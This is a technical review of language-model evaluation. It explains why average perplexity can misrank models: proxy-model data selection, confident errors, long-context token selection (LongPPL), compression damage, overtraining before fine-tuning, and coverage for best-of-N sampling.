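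Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models with 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora. The ordinary web collections ranked in roughly the same order at every model size. The only large change in rank was for MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and written instructions. It was near the bottom for the smallest models but about level with FineWeb-Edu for the largest.

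This rise came almost entirely from two of the eleven benchmarks. The largest MixtureVitae model scored 39% on MMLU and 49% on CommonsenseQA, where the FineWeb-Edu model scored 26% and 21%, about the same as guessing. On the other nine benchmarks, the FineWeb-Edu model averaged 64% and the MixtureVitae model 59%. Training on MixtureVitae may have taught the models to handle exam-style questions, a skill that shows up only once a model is large enough.

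Repetition can also reverse a ranking, even over a small range of model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares different amounts of repetition of the same Wikipedia-based text. Models with 35 million parameters had a lower loss with a repetition count of 36 than with 24, but at 80 million parameters the loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24. Larger models can memorise more, which probably explains why they benefit less from repetition. Measuring the smaller models more precisely would not have revealed the reversal.

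Some reversals come from the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a DataComp-LM corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version. With a 125-million-parameter model, a slight increase in the learning rate changed which corpus performed better, on both loss and the average of five benchmarks. Small models are sensitive to tuning, and the best settings differ between corpora. Giving every corpus the same settings may therefore unfairly favour the corpora that those settings happen to suit.

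Tuning every small model separately would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues suggest using a learning rate 30 to 300 times lower than usual. They ranked 23 corpora by loss on the Pile, and the lower rate raised the rank correlation between the small models and carefully tuned billion-parameter models above 0.95. However, their analysis shows that with a very low learning rate, the result depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. Some of the agreement may therefore arise only because a corpus's similarity to the Pile doesn't change with model size, which makes it weaker evidence that the method finds the best corpus for other tasks.

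### Data chosen for known benchmarks

All these methods choose data by its results on a known test, so the chosen data may do worse on untested tasks. Thrush and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since text selected for one benchmark usually gave the best score on that benchmark. MixtureVitae's near-tie with FineWeb-Edu depended on just two benchmarks.

Using many different benchmarks reduces the risk. Thrush and colleagues' later experiments averaged scores across 22 benchmarks, and a corpus can't easily score best on all of them just by resembling one. The 0.81 correlation for the combined proxy metrics is also encouraging because it was measured on benchmarks left out of the fitting, although that test ranked finished models, not corpora.

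A developer can run a similar check by keeping some benchmarks out of the selection and using them only to test the chosen corpus. The held-out benchmarks should differ in kind from the others, because a new set of multiple-choice questions would reward many of the same features. The existing evidence is narrow because the target ranking of the 25 corpora rests mainly on multiple-choice tests. The proxy metrics have not yet been shown to select good data for difficult reasoning, translation or open-ended writing.

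## What average perplexity hides: confident errors, rare tokens and lost skills

Average loss can make the better of two models look worse in two ways. It depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right, and it weights every token equally, so thousands of easy tokens can outweigh the few that decide whether an answer is correct.

### Confidence and accuracy

Veličković and colleagues separate accuracy from confidence with a simplified model of a yes-or-no task. The model is right on a share a of the questions and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. The correct answer therefore has a probability of 1 − γ when the model is right and γ when it is wrong. The average loss, or log-perplexity, is:

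log-perplexity = −a × ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × ln γ

Choosing between models by perplexity can favour the less accurate one. A model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.50 nats, while one with 85% accuracy and 99% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.70 nats, because each wrong answer incurs a loss of 4.6 nats.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
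| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 |
| 77% | 80% | 0.54 |

The overconfident model has a slightly worse perplexity than a coin toss, and would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the model that is right 80% of the time. Too little confidence can also reverse a ranking. In the last two rows, an underconfident model that is right 90% of the time has a higher perplexity than one that is right 77% of the time.

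For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so it penalises a model that assigns 99% probability to its answers but is wrong 15% of the time. This penalty is reasonable if the user needs reliable probabilities, but misleading if the user only wants as many correct answers as possible.

Uniform overconfidence is easy to correct by changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities without changing which answer it ranks first. At 85% confidence, the more accurate model would have the lower loss, at 0.42 nats. But finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers, and a developer who has those can measure accuracy directly.

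### One wrong bit in a long string

Average perplexity can almost completely hide an error if the text is long enough. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a copying task, in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must reproduce the string exactly. If the model can copy some string confidently at any length, it must copy other strings wrongly with hardly any effect on its perplexity.

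The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, if their method of encoding word positions meets a mathematical condition called compactness. Most common methods do. It also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable bit and that no log-probability falls below some fixed limit. Finally, there must be an endless string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. The proof has four steps:

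1. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues concerns two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol. If they differ in a small enough share of positions, the model gives nearly the same probabilities for both.
2. Flipping one bit in a string of N bits changes a share of roughly 1/N, which is small enough once N is large.
3. The model therefore outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.
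4. The loss on that bit may be large, but it has an upper limit, so dividing it by N makes its effect on the average as small as one likes.

Suppose a model copying a string of bits gets one bit wrong, giving its correct value a probability of 0.001, and gives the correct value of every other bit a probability of 0.999. Its average loss is 0.69 nats per bit on a string of 10 bits, 0.0079 on 1,000 bits and 0.0017 on 10,000 bits. If it also gave the wrong bit's correct value a probability of 0.999, its average loss would be 0.0010 at every length. Averaging the loss over the string also weakens the training signal from the wrong bit, so further training does little to correct the error.

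The required string length depends on the model, and the theorem gives no general figure. Veličković and colleagues tested for the effect in a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply while the perplexities of the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early.

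### A test on longer strings

Veličković and colleagues also tested the parity task, in which a model predicts whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Each string has a single answer, so easy tokens can't offset a mistake. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the checkpoints on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

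On familiar lengths, log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the F1 score, which equals accuracy in the form used here. At 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

The experiment shows that perplexity can rank models backwards on out-of-distribution inputs, but not how often this happens in practice. All the checkpoints came from one run of a small model, and the researchers chose parity because transformers are bad at extending it to longer strings. Huang and colleagues found that published models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks closely tracked their bits per character. The copying theorem applies to large models, but it concerns almost identical inputs, such as two long ledgers that differ in one digit, so it gives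 no reason to expect backwards rankings on everyday questions.

### Low perplexity without long-range reading

In most long documents, a full-size language model can predict the next word well from the last few pages, so its average loss may show little about whether it can use earlier pages.

In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three models that can read more than 100,000 tokens. They measured each model's loss on 50 books, using up to 76,000 tokens at a time. They also gave each model 3,200 lines naming people and their cats, then asked for the name of one person's cat. YaRN had the lowest loss, 1.88 nats, but gave the right name only 6.5% of the time. LongLoRA had a loss of 2.00 nats and gave the right name 48.5% of the time. LongLoRA also did best at summarising meetings and answering questions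 about stories.

Llama 2, whose context window holds only about 4,000 tokens, had a loss of 1.94 on the same books, lower than two of the three long-context models. The comparison slightly favours Llama 2 because it predicted almost every token from a full 4,000 tokens of context, while the other models had little context at the start of each 76,000-token chunk. The study compared too few models, one of them with a different tokenizer, to show that loss and long-context ability are unrelated in general. It does show that a model can predict a book well even when most of the book doesn't fit in its context window.

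### LongPPL

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens whose perplexity reflects long-context performance. They started with LongEval, a benchmark in which a model must retrieve a number from a long list. Accuracy correlated closely with the perplexity of the number itself, but not with that of the surrounding words, such as "the content in line".

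Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model, which they call the evaluator, to find tokens that depend on distant context. The evaluator predicts each token twice, once from the full text before it and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts if it passes two tests:

ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | last 4,096 tokens) > 2

ln p(token | full text) > −2

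The first test requires the full text to make the token at least 7.4 times more probable. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the full text, which removes tokens that are hard to predict however much one has read. The resulting measure, LongPPL, is the tested model's ordinary perplexity on the tokens that remain. These invented examples show how the selection works:

| Token | Probability from last 4,096 tokens | Probability from full text | Counted? |
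|---|---|---|---|
| A name introduced in chapter one | 0.02 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A common word | 0.50 | 0.60 | No, the gain is too small |
| A long reference code | 0.001 | 0.05 | No, still too hard |

On the LongEval answers, where the correct selection is known, the two tests together separated answer tokens from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy. Fang and colleagues then calculated both kinds of perplexity on 50 government reports and compared them with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores.

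| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, with more weight on those that need distant context | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The weighted version probably did worse because ordinary tokens still dominated it. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports depended strongly on distant context, and the weights could not exceed 5. Even if a tenth of the tokens had the maximum weight and the rest had a weight of 1, that tenth would carry only 36% of the total weight.

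The evaluator needs to be good at reading long texts but doesn't need to be enormous, since Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model. Letting each model choose its own tokens failed, probably because a model that misses a distant clue also leaves out the token that would reveal the mistake.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. This seems to contradict the finding that few tokens depend on distant context, but both can be true, because most of the improvements may be tiny and some other tokens became harder to predict.

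LongPPL is less useful outside long documents. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that LongPPL often became unstable on texts with fewer than 10 selected tokens. On short chains of reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with the results of interest, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

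### Similar loss, different long-context ability

Training many similar models on the same text gives a cleaner test than comparing published ones. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, then trained each on another 10 billion tokens in longer sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer, data and training schedule, but they differed in four design choices, including whether some layers could use only nearby text and whether parts of the network shared stored information to save memory.

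Scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. The table shows how much of this variation each measure explained:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the long-text training | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on the best of 11 held-out texts | 0.39 |
| Average result on 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Number of unfavourable design choices | 0.67 |

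Even the loss on long text explained almost none of the variation. Counting design choices explained much more, and still had an R² of 0.61 on models left out of the fit. LongPPL agreed closely with HELMET and RULER, so a measure based on loss can work if it uses the right tokens.

These results are an important exception to the link between perplexity and capability. The models were trained on the same data and had similar losses, but their ability to use long texts differed greatly. The differences persisted with more training. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long text than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

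### Is the average or the logarithm to blame?

Fang and colleagues argue that the problem is averaging over all tokens, and that log-probability works well once the right tokens are chosen. Their results support this, since LongPPL keeps the logarithm and changes only which tokens count, but has a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores, compared with −0.11 for standard perplexity. Averaging also discards information in other settings, which may be why individual token probabilities slightly improved the forecasts in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

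Veličković and colleagues accept that averaging causes problems but argue that the logarithm in perplexity causes others. It penalises a confident mistake so heavily that a less confident model can score better than a more accurate one, even on a task with a single correct answer. Choosing better tokens to average over can't correct this.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on long sequences of short sums, using position interpolation, a technique that rescales positions in a long text to fit the range the model saw in training. Position interpolation could lower overall perplexity even when the model got few answers exactly right. At about 16,000 tokens, perplexity on the answer tokens was around 16, worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among ten digits would give.

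Measuring perplexity on the answers alone reveals a failure that the overall average hid, but a perplexity of 16 does not show how many answers are wrong. A model would also have a perplexity of 16 if it were right with near certainty 60% of the time and gave the correct digit a probability of 0.001 the rest of the time. That is worse than the perplexity of 10 from uniform guessing, which is right only 10% of the time.

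For long documents, averaging looks like the main problem, because changing which tokens were counted restored most of the correlation. The logarithm probably matters more when models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, which is more likely on unfamiliar inputs. A developer can address both problems by selecting the important tokens, then checking how often the model's top choice is correct.

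### Compressed models that lose one skill

A single average also can't show which of a model's skills have deteriorated. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, by storing parameters with fewer bits (quantisation) or setting many of them to zero (pruning). They often use perplexity as a quick check for damage. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on Llama 3.1 8B with six compression methods and ten financial tasks. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 7.22 on Wikipedia text. The table shows how many points each compressed version lost on average, leaving out one classification task where every model scored close to chance.

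| Method | Type | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Quantisation | 7.33 | −0.2 (a gain) | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | Quantisation | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Quantisation | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Quantisation | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | Pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranked all six methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it ranked GPTQ ahead of AWQ and RTN, although GPTQ lost more points than either. This may be partly because GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to round the parameters, and this sample also came from Wikipedia. The compressed model may therefore have preserved its predictions on Wikipedia better than its ability to calculate.

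Perplexity did detect the severe damage, since both pruned models had clearly higher perplexity and much lower scores. But it could not show that Wanda had lost about twice as many points on numerical questions as on classification. It also can't directly detect unfinished answers, because the model doesn't generate any answers during the measurement. The most damaged pruned model reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on about 45% of questions, usually because it repeated itself or lost track of the problem. The uncompressed models typically reached that limit on fewer than 4%.

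### Which tokens make the difference?

Token-level perplexity can also test whether a model prefers a correct sentence for the expected reason. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each prompt contained both sentences and labelled them either correctly or the wrong way round. A model passed if it gave the correctly labelled prompt a lower perplexity.

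The researchers then measured how much of the difference in loss between the two prompts came from the decisive words, here "herself" and "himself". If the absolute differences in token loss add up to 3 nats and the decisive words account for 1.2 nats, their share is 40%. In a trial with nonsense words and one real word, the real word accounted for most of the difference, as expected.

In the main tests, which covered grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes, the decisive words had more influence than other words but did not explain the whole difference. Across four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy was not correlated with the share of the difference that these words explained. Their contribution was at most half on two grammar tasks, according to a second measure that adjusts for the influence of a typical token. Some of the rest came from full stops, perhaps because the models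 predicted that the sentence would continue.

Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected linguistic ones. They may be right, but changing a word also changes what is likely to follow it, so even a model that has fully learned the grammar may predict later words differently. To show that a model relies on the wrong cue, researchers would need to change that cue while keeping the grammar the same, then check whether the model's preference changes.

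## Why models with equal perplexity differ after further training

Developers often compare base models by perplexity, but most people use a model only after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Two base models can predict text equally well and still respond differently to that later training.

### Equal loss, different transfer

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with artificial text. They generated the text from a random grammar, a simple statistical model and a restricted version of the language model OPT, so they could calculate the true probability of every token. They trained models, mostly transformers with up to 730 million parameters, to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. Training continued until the loss was almost equal to the entropy of the text.

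In experiments, three changes affected how well models did on later tasks without changing the models' loss. Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling improved the results, as did using a larger network. Adding a second training objective, designed to spoil later learning, made the results worse.

Liu and colleagues compared the models by freezing each network and training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal values. For the grammar data, the probe had to identify hidden parts of a sentence's structure.

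| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

For the last row, the researchers gave the classifier the true token probabilities instead of using a trained network. This is equivalent to a model with the lowest possible loss, but the classifier did worst on both tasks with this input. A trained network's internal values evidently contain useful information about sentence structure that its predictions alone do not provide.

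### Flatness

Liu and colleagues found that flatness tracked these differences. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters hardly raise the loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it a lot. The usual measure is the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which adds up the curvature of the loss along every parameter. If every parameter of a fully trained model changes by a small random amount with standard deviation s, then

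average rise in loss ≈ ½ × s² × Tr(H)

On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. With s = 0.1, the formula gives a rise in loss of 0.04 nats for the ordinary model and 0.10 for the spoiled one. Larger models were also flatter, with the trace falling from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased at nearly constant loss, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

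Ordinary training tends to find flat regions because each update uses a random sample of text, which keeps the parameters moving even after the average loss has reached its minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a very small learning rate, this random movement gradually shifts the model towards flatter regions. This could explain why the models kept improving after their loss had stopped falling.

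A simpler proof shows why flatness might help with new tasks. In it, a small transformer learns to restore a hidden bracket in a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can do so by counting the two kinds, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions reach the lowest possible loss, but the counting solution is the flattest, and it also works on strings with unequal numbers of brackets.

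These results may not apply to current language models. For two of the three datasets, the later tasks used sentences from the same source as the training text, so they did not test out-of-distribution generalisation. The tasks required classification, not written answers. Reaching the minimum loss on real text would also have taken too much compute, and models further from that minimum may behave differently.

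### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested how well perplexity on real text predicts performance after fine-tuning. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, the mixture of sources, document length and whether each document was labelled with its source. They then fine-tuned all 50 models on three kinds of task and measured how often perplexity and the other indicators correctly predicted the better model in a pair. Guessing would be right for half of the 1,225 pairs.

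| Indicator | Common-sense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with retrieved documents, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Choosing between models by ordinary perplexity gave the wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Perplexity on short passages removed from a text, which the model has to restore, was a much better guide. So was the base model's score on questions with retrieved documents, even for predicting the other two kinds of task. The classifier was evaluated on models left out of its training. On those models, choosing by the retrieved-document score alone was correct 69%, 72% and 68% of the time for the three kinds of task, so combining indicators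 in the classifier helped on two of them.

The model with the higher perplexity did better after fine-tuning more than 60% of the time, so perplexity was still informative, but in the opposite direction from the usual assumption. The different training objectives probably explain much of this. Some models were trained to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, while others were trained to restore hidden passages, which earlier research had found to be good preparation for fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using perplexity to compare models with different objectives, but weaker evidence about models that were all trained on next-token prediction.

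Even the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time, and it was less reliable when the two models performed similarly after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it to choose a small set of candidates, which a developer would then fine-tune and test.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Over-training lowers a small model's loss, but it can also make the model easier to damage in fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower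 on several standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. They did not see it in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The larger model may be safer because of its size, or it may not have been trained long enough for the problem to start.

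The researchers point out a weakness in this comparison. All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one training run, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more pretraining. To remove this difference, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

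Longer pretraining improves the base model but increases the damage from later changes such as fine-tuning. For example, if extra pretraining lowers the base model's loss on ordinary text from 3.00 to 2.95 nats, but fine-tuning then adds 0.18 nats instead of 0.10, the fine-tuned model ends up with a loss of 3.13 nats, compared with 3.10 without the extra pretraining.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may learn less of the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually led to higher perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets they describe, including school mathematics and Python code. On two datasets, both for classification, performance on the new task itself got worse.

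Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that lowering the learning rate during pretraining moves the model into a sharper region of the loss landscape, which increases forgetting during fine-tuning. This may explain part of the OLMo-1B result. The small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate can't explain their results, but the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. The effect of the learning rate also helps reconcile these findings with those of Liu and colleagues, whose models became flatter with longer training. Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had reached its minimum, which rarely happens in pretraining on web text.

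*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) describes a threshold in the fine-tuning learning rate above which forgetting becomes catastrophic. Below it, a third pass over the data improved performance on the new task slightly, but less than two passes at a higher rate did. The problem persisted in larger models. Most of the loss appeared in tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, so multiple-choice benchmarks like those in Springer and colleagues' comparison may miss some of the damage.

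### A test on molecules

Outside ordinary text, the link between loss and later performance can be weaker still. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with up to 204 million parameters on 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens. The models learned to fill in hidden symbols in text formulas that describe the structure of molecules. The researchers then tested how well the models predicted 36 molecular properties.

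Pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, data or compute. Increasing model size usually improved the predictions too. For a 4.9-million-parameter model, however, increasing the data beyond 2.7 billion tokens helped little and sometimes made results worse. Performance in the longest run peaked before the end of the first pass through the training data. On 26 of the 36 tasks, linear-probe results tended to get worse as that run continued and the loss fell.

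The models got better at predicting the symbols in a molecule's formula without getting better at predicting its properties. Unfamiliar test molecules do not explain this, because the loss on those molecules fell too. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of flatness, did not reliably predict performance either, so flatness cannot generally replace loss as a predictor. These models are small and work very differently from a chatbot, but the results show that the problem is not specific to English benchmarks.

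### Coverage

Coverage describes how a model spreads probability over complete answers, whereas flatness describes how it responds to changes in its parameters. Many systems use best-of-N sampling, in which they generate N answers to a question and use a checker to keep the best one. This works only if good answers are probable enough that at least one is likely to appear in N attempts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of how often a model fails to provide this:

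Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete answer drawn from the training distribution, p(y|x) is the answer's true probability under that distribution and q(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. A lower Cov value means better coverage, despite the name. If Cov₁₀₀ is 5%, the model gives 5% of answers a probability at least 100 times too low.

Cov_N and the loss are both related to the distribution of X = ln(p/q) across answers. The average of X is the KL divergence for complete answers, which is the part of the loss that comes from model error. Cov_N is the probability that X is at least ln N, so it describes the tail of the distribution. Two models can therefore have the same average X but very different values of Cov_N.

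In this invented example, ten questions have one right answer each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.37 on all ten | 1 on nine, 0.000045 on the tenth |
| KL divergence (nats per answer) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 10% |
| Questions solved in 1 attempt, on average | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Questions solved in 10 attempts, on average | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Questions solved in 100 attempts, on average | 10.0 | 9.0 |

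Models A and B have the same perplexity, but B is much better with one attempt and A is better with ten. More attempts hardly help B because it assigns almost no probability to the tenth answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to work. Here, p is any reference that answers the task well. If Cov_M is at most 50% and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), the success rate of best-of-N falls short of the reference's by at most Cov_M + ε. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 921 attempts keep the shortfall within Cov₁₀₀ plus one percentage point.

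They also prove that good coverage is necessary if the method has to work for every possible task:

1. Take all the answers whose probability under the model is at least 2N times too low.
2. Define a task on which only those answers count as correct.
3. The reference succeeds on this task with probability Cov₂N.
4. One attempt by the model succeeds with probability at most Cov₂N/(2N), so N attempts succeed with probability at most half of Cov₂N.

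The training data must also contain good answers. If only 10% of the answers in the data are correct, the error in the guarantee can be ten times larger.

### Why low loss guarantees so little

The average of X limits how large its tail can be, so a low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ (ln N − 1)

This requires about e^(KL/ε) attempts to keep the share of failures below ε. KL here is the divergence over the complete answer, so it usually grows with the answer's length. For example, a divergence of only 0.01 nats per token, about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refitted scaling law, adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Keeping failures below 10% then requires about e^(10/0.1) = e¹⁰⁰ attempts, or roughly 3 × 10⁴³. For an answer twice as long, the bound rises to e²⁰⁰.

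This number is so large because the bound allows for the worst case, in which nearly all of the divergence comes from a tenth of the answers, each with an X of about 100. If X were 10 for every answer and each question had one right answer, the average loss would be the same, but about 50,000 attempts would give a 90% chance of success.

The loss can be infinite even when coverage is good. Suppose an outcome happens once in 1,000 cases but never appears in 500 training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.1%, no matter how large N is.

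Chen and colleagues argue that next-token prediction nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. If a model's probability for a training example is at least N times too low, its loss on that example is at least ln N nats higher than the true distribution's. A model with many such examples would fit the training data badly, so training would favour a different one. Their bound on Cov_N does not explicitly depend on answer length, and its main term shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N. The bound assumes that one of the available models matches the true distribution exactly and that training finds the best-fitting model, neither of which is guaranteed in practice. For a simpler kind of model, they also prove that a basic training method can produce worse coverage on longer sequences, and that limiting the size of each update removes this dependence on length.

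### The graph experiments

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are networks of points joined by one-way links. In one experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used the path chosen by one of two opposite hidden rules. One rule applied to 90% of the graphs and the other to the remaining 10%. A calculation over half the points in the graph determined which rule applied, and this calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

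During training, KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage first improved and then got worse. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can't tell which of two rules applies, and at first gives each rule's path a probability of 50%. Later it learns how common the rules are, and gives the more common rule's path 90% and the other 10%.

| | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
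| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov₅ | 0% | 10% |
| Success with 1 attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success with 5 attempts | 97% | 94% |

The change halves the divergence and greatly improves the first attempt. But it makes the path for the rarer rule so unlikely that five attempts find it only 41% of the time, so overall success with five attempts falls. In the real experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but coverage predicted it better with many. Chen and colleagues cite separate experiments in which success with many attempts also fell as pretraining continued.

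A second experiment varied the length of the paths. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, mostly because of a small share of graphs that the model couldn't learn, while coverage stayed about the same. Both experiments used tasks built to produce these effects, so they show that loss and coverage don't always change together, but not how often they diverge in ordinary language models.

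### Why developers can't measure coverage directly

The true probability p of an answer in real text is unknown, so p/q can't be calculated. Developers can still compare the KL divergences of two models by subtracting their losses, because the entropy of the text cancels out. They can't compare coverage this way, because it depends on the true probability of each answer. In distillation, p/q can be calculated because the training text comes from a teacher model whose probabilities are known.

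Chen and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints in a tournament. A checkpoint's score against a rival is the share of held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. Its overall score is the highest of these shares, and the checkpoint with the lowest overall score wins. In the simplified example with N = 5, the 50–50 model gives the path five times as much probability as the 90–10 model does on the rarer 10% of graphs, so the 90–10 model scores 10%. On the common graphs, the 90–10 model gives the path only 1.8 times as much probability, which is below the threshold, so the 50–50 model scores 0% and wins. In the graph experiment, this method picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

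The tournament can find the best of the available checkpoints, but it can't measure how good that checkpoint's coverage is. When a program can check the answers, it is simpler to measure pass@N, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in N attempts.

### From base-model loss to results after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model when its attempt reaches the right answer, so a model that never reaches one receives no useful reward. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, at least one succeeds 73% of the time when a correct solution has a probability of 1 in 50, but only 0.6% of the time when the probability is 1 in 10,000. For a 1,000-token solution, the difference in loss between these two cases is about 0.005 nats per token, which is smaller than the typical error of a good loss forecast.

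Success over repeated attempts is a more direct indicator. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning applied to checkpoints from early in pretraining. Base models that solved more problems in k attempts generally still did so after reinforcement learning. This fits the coverage theory, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed.

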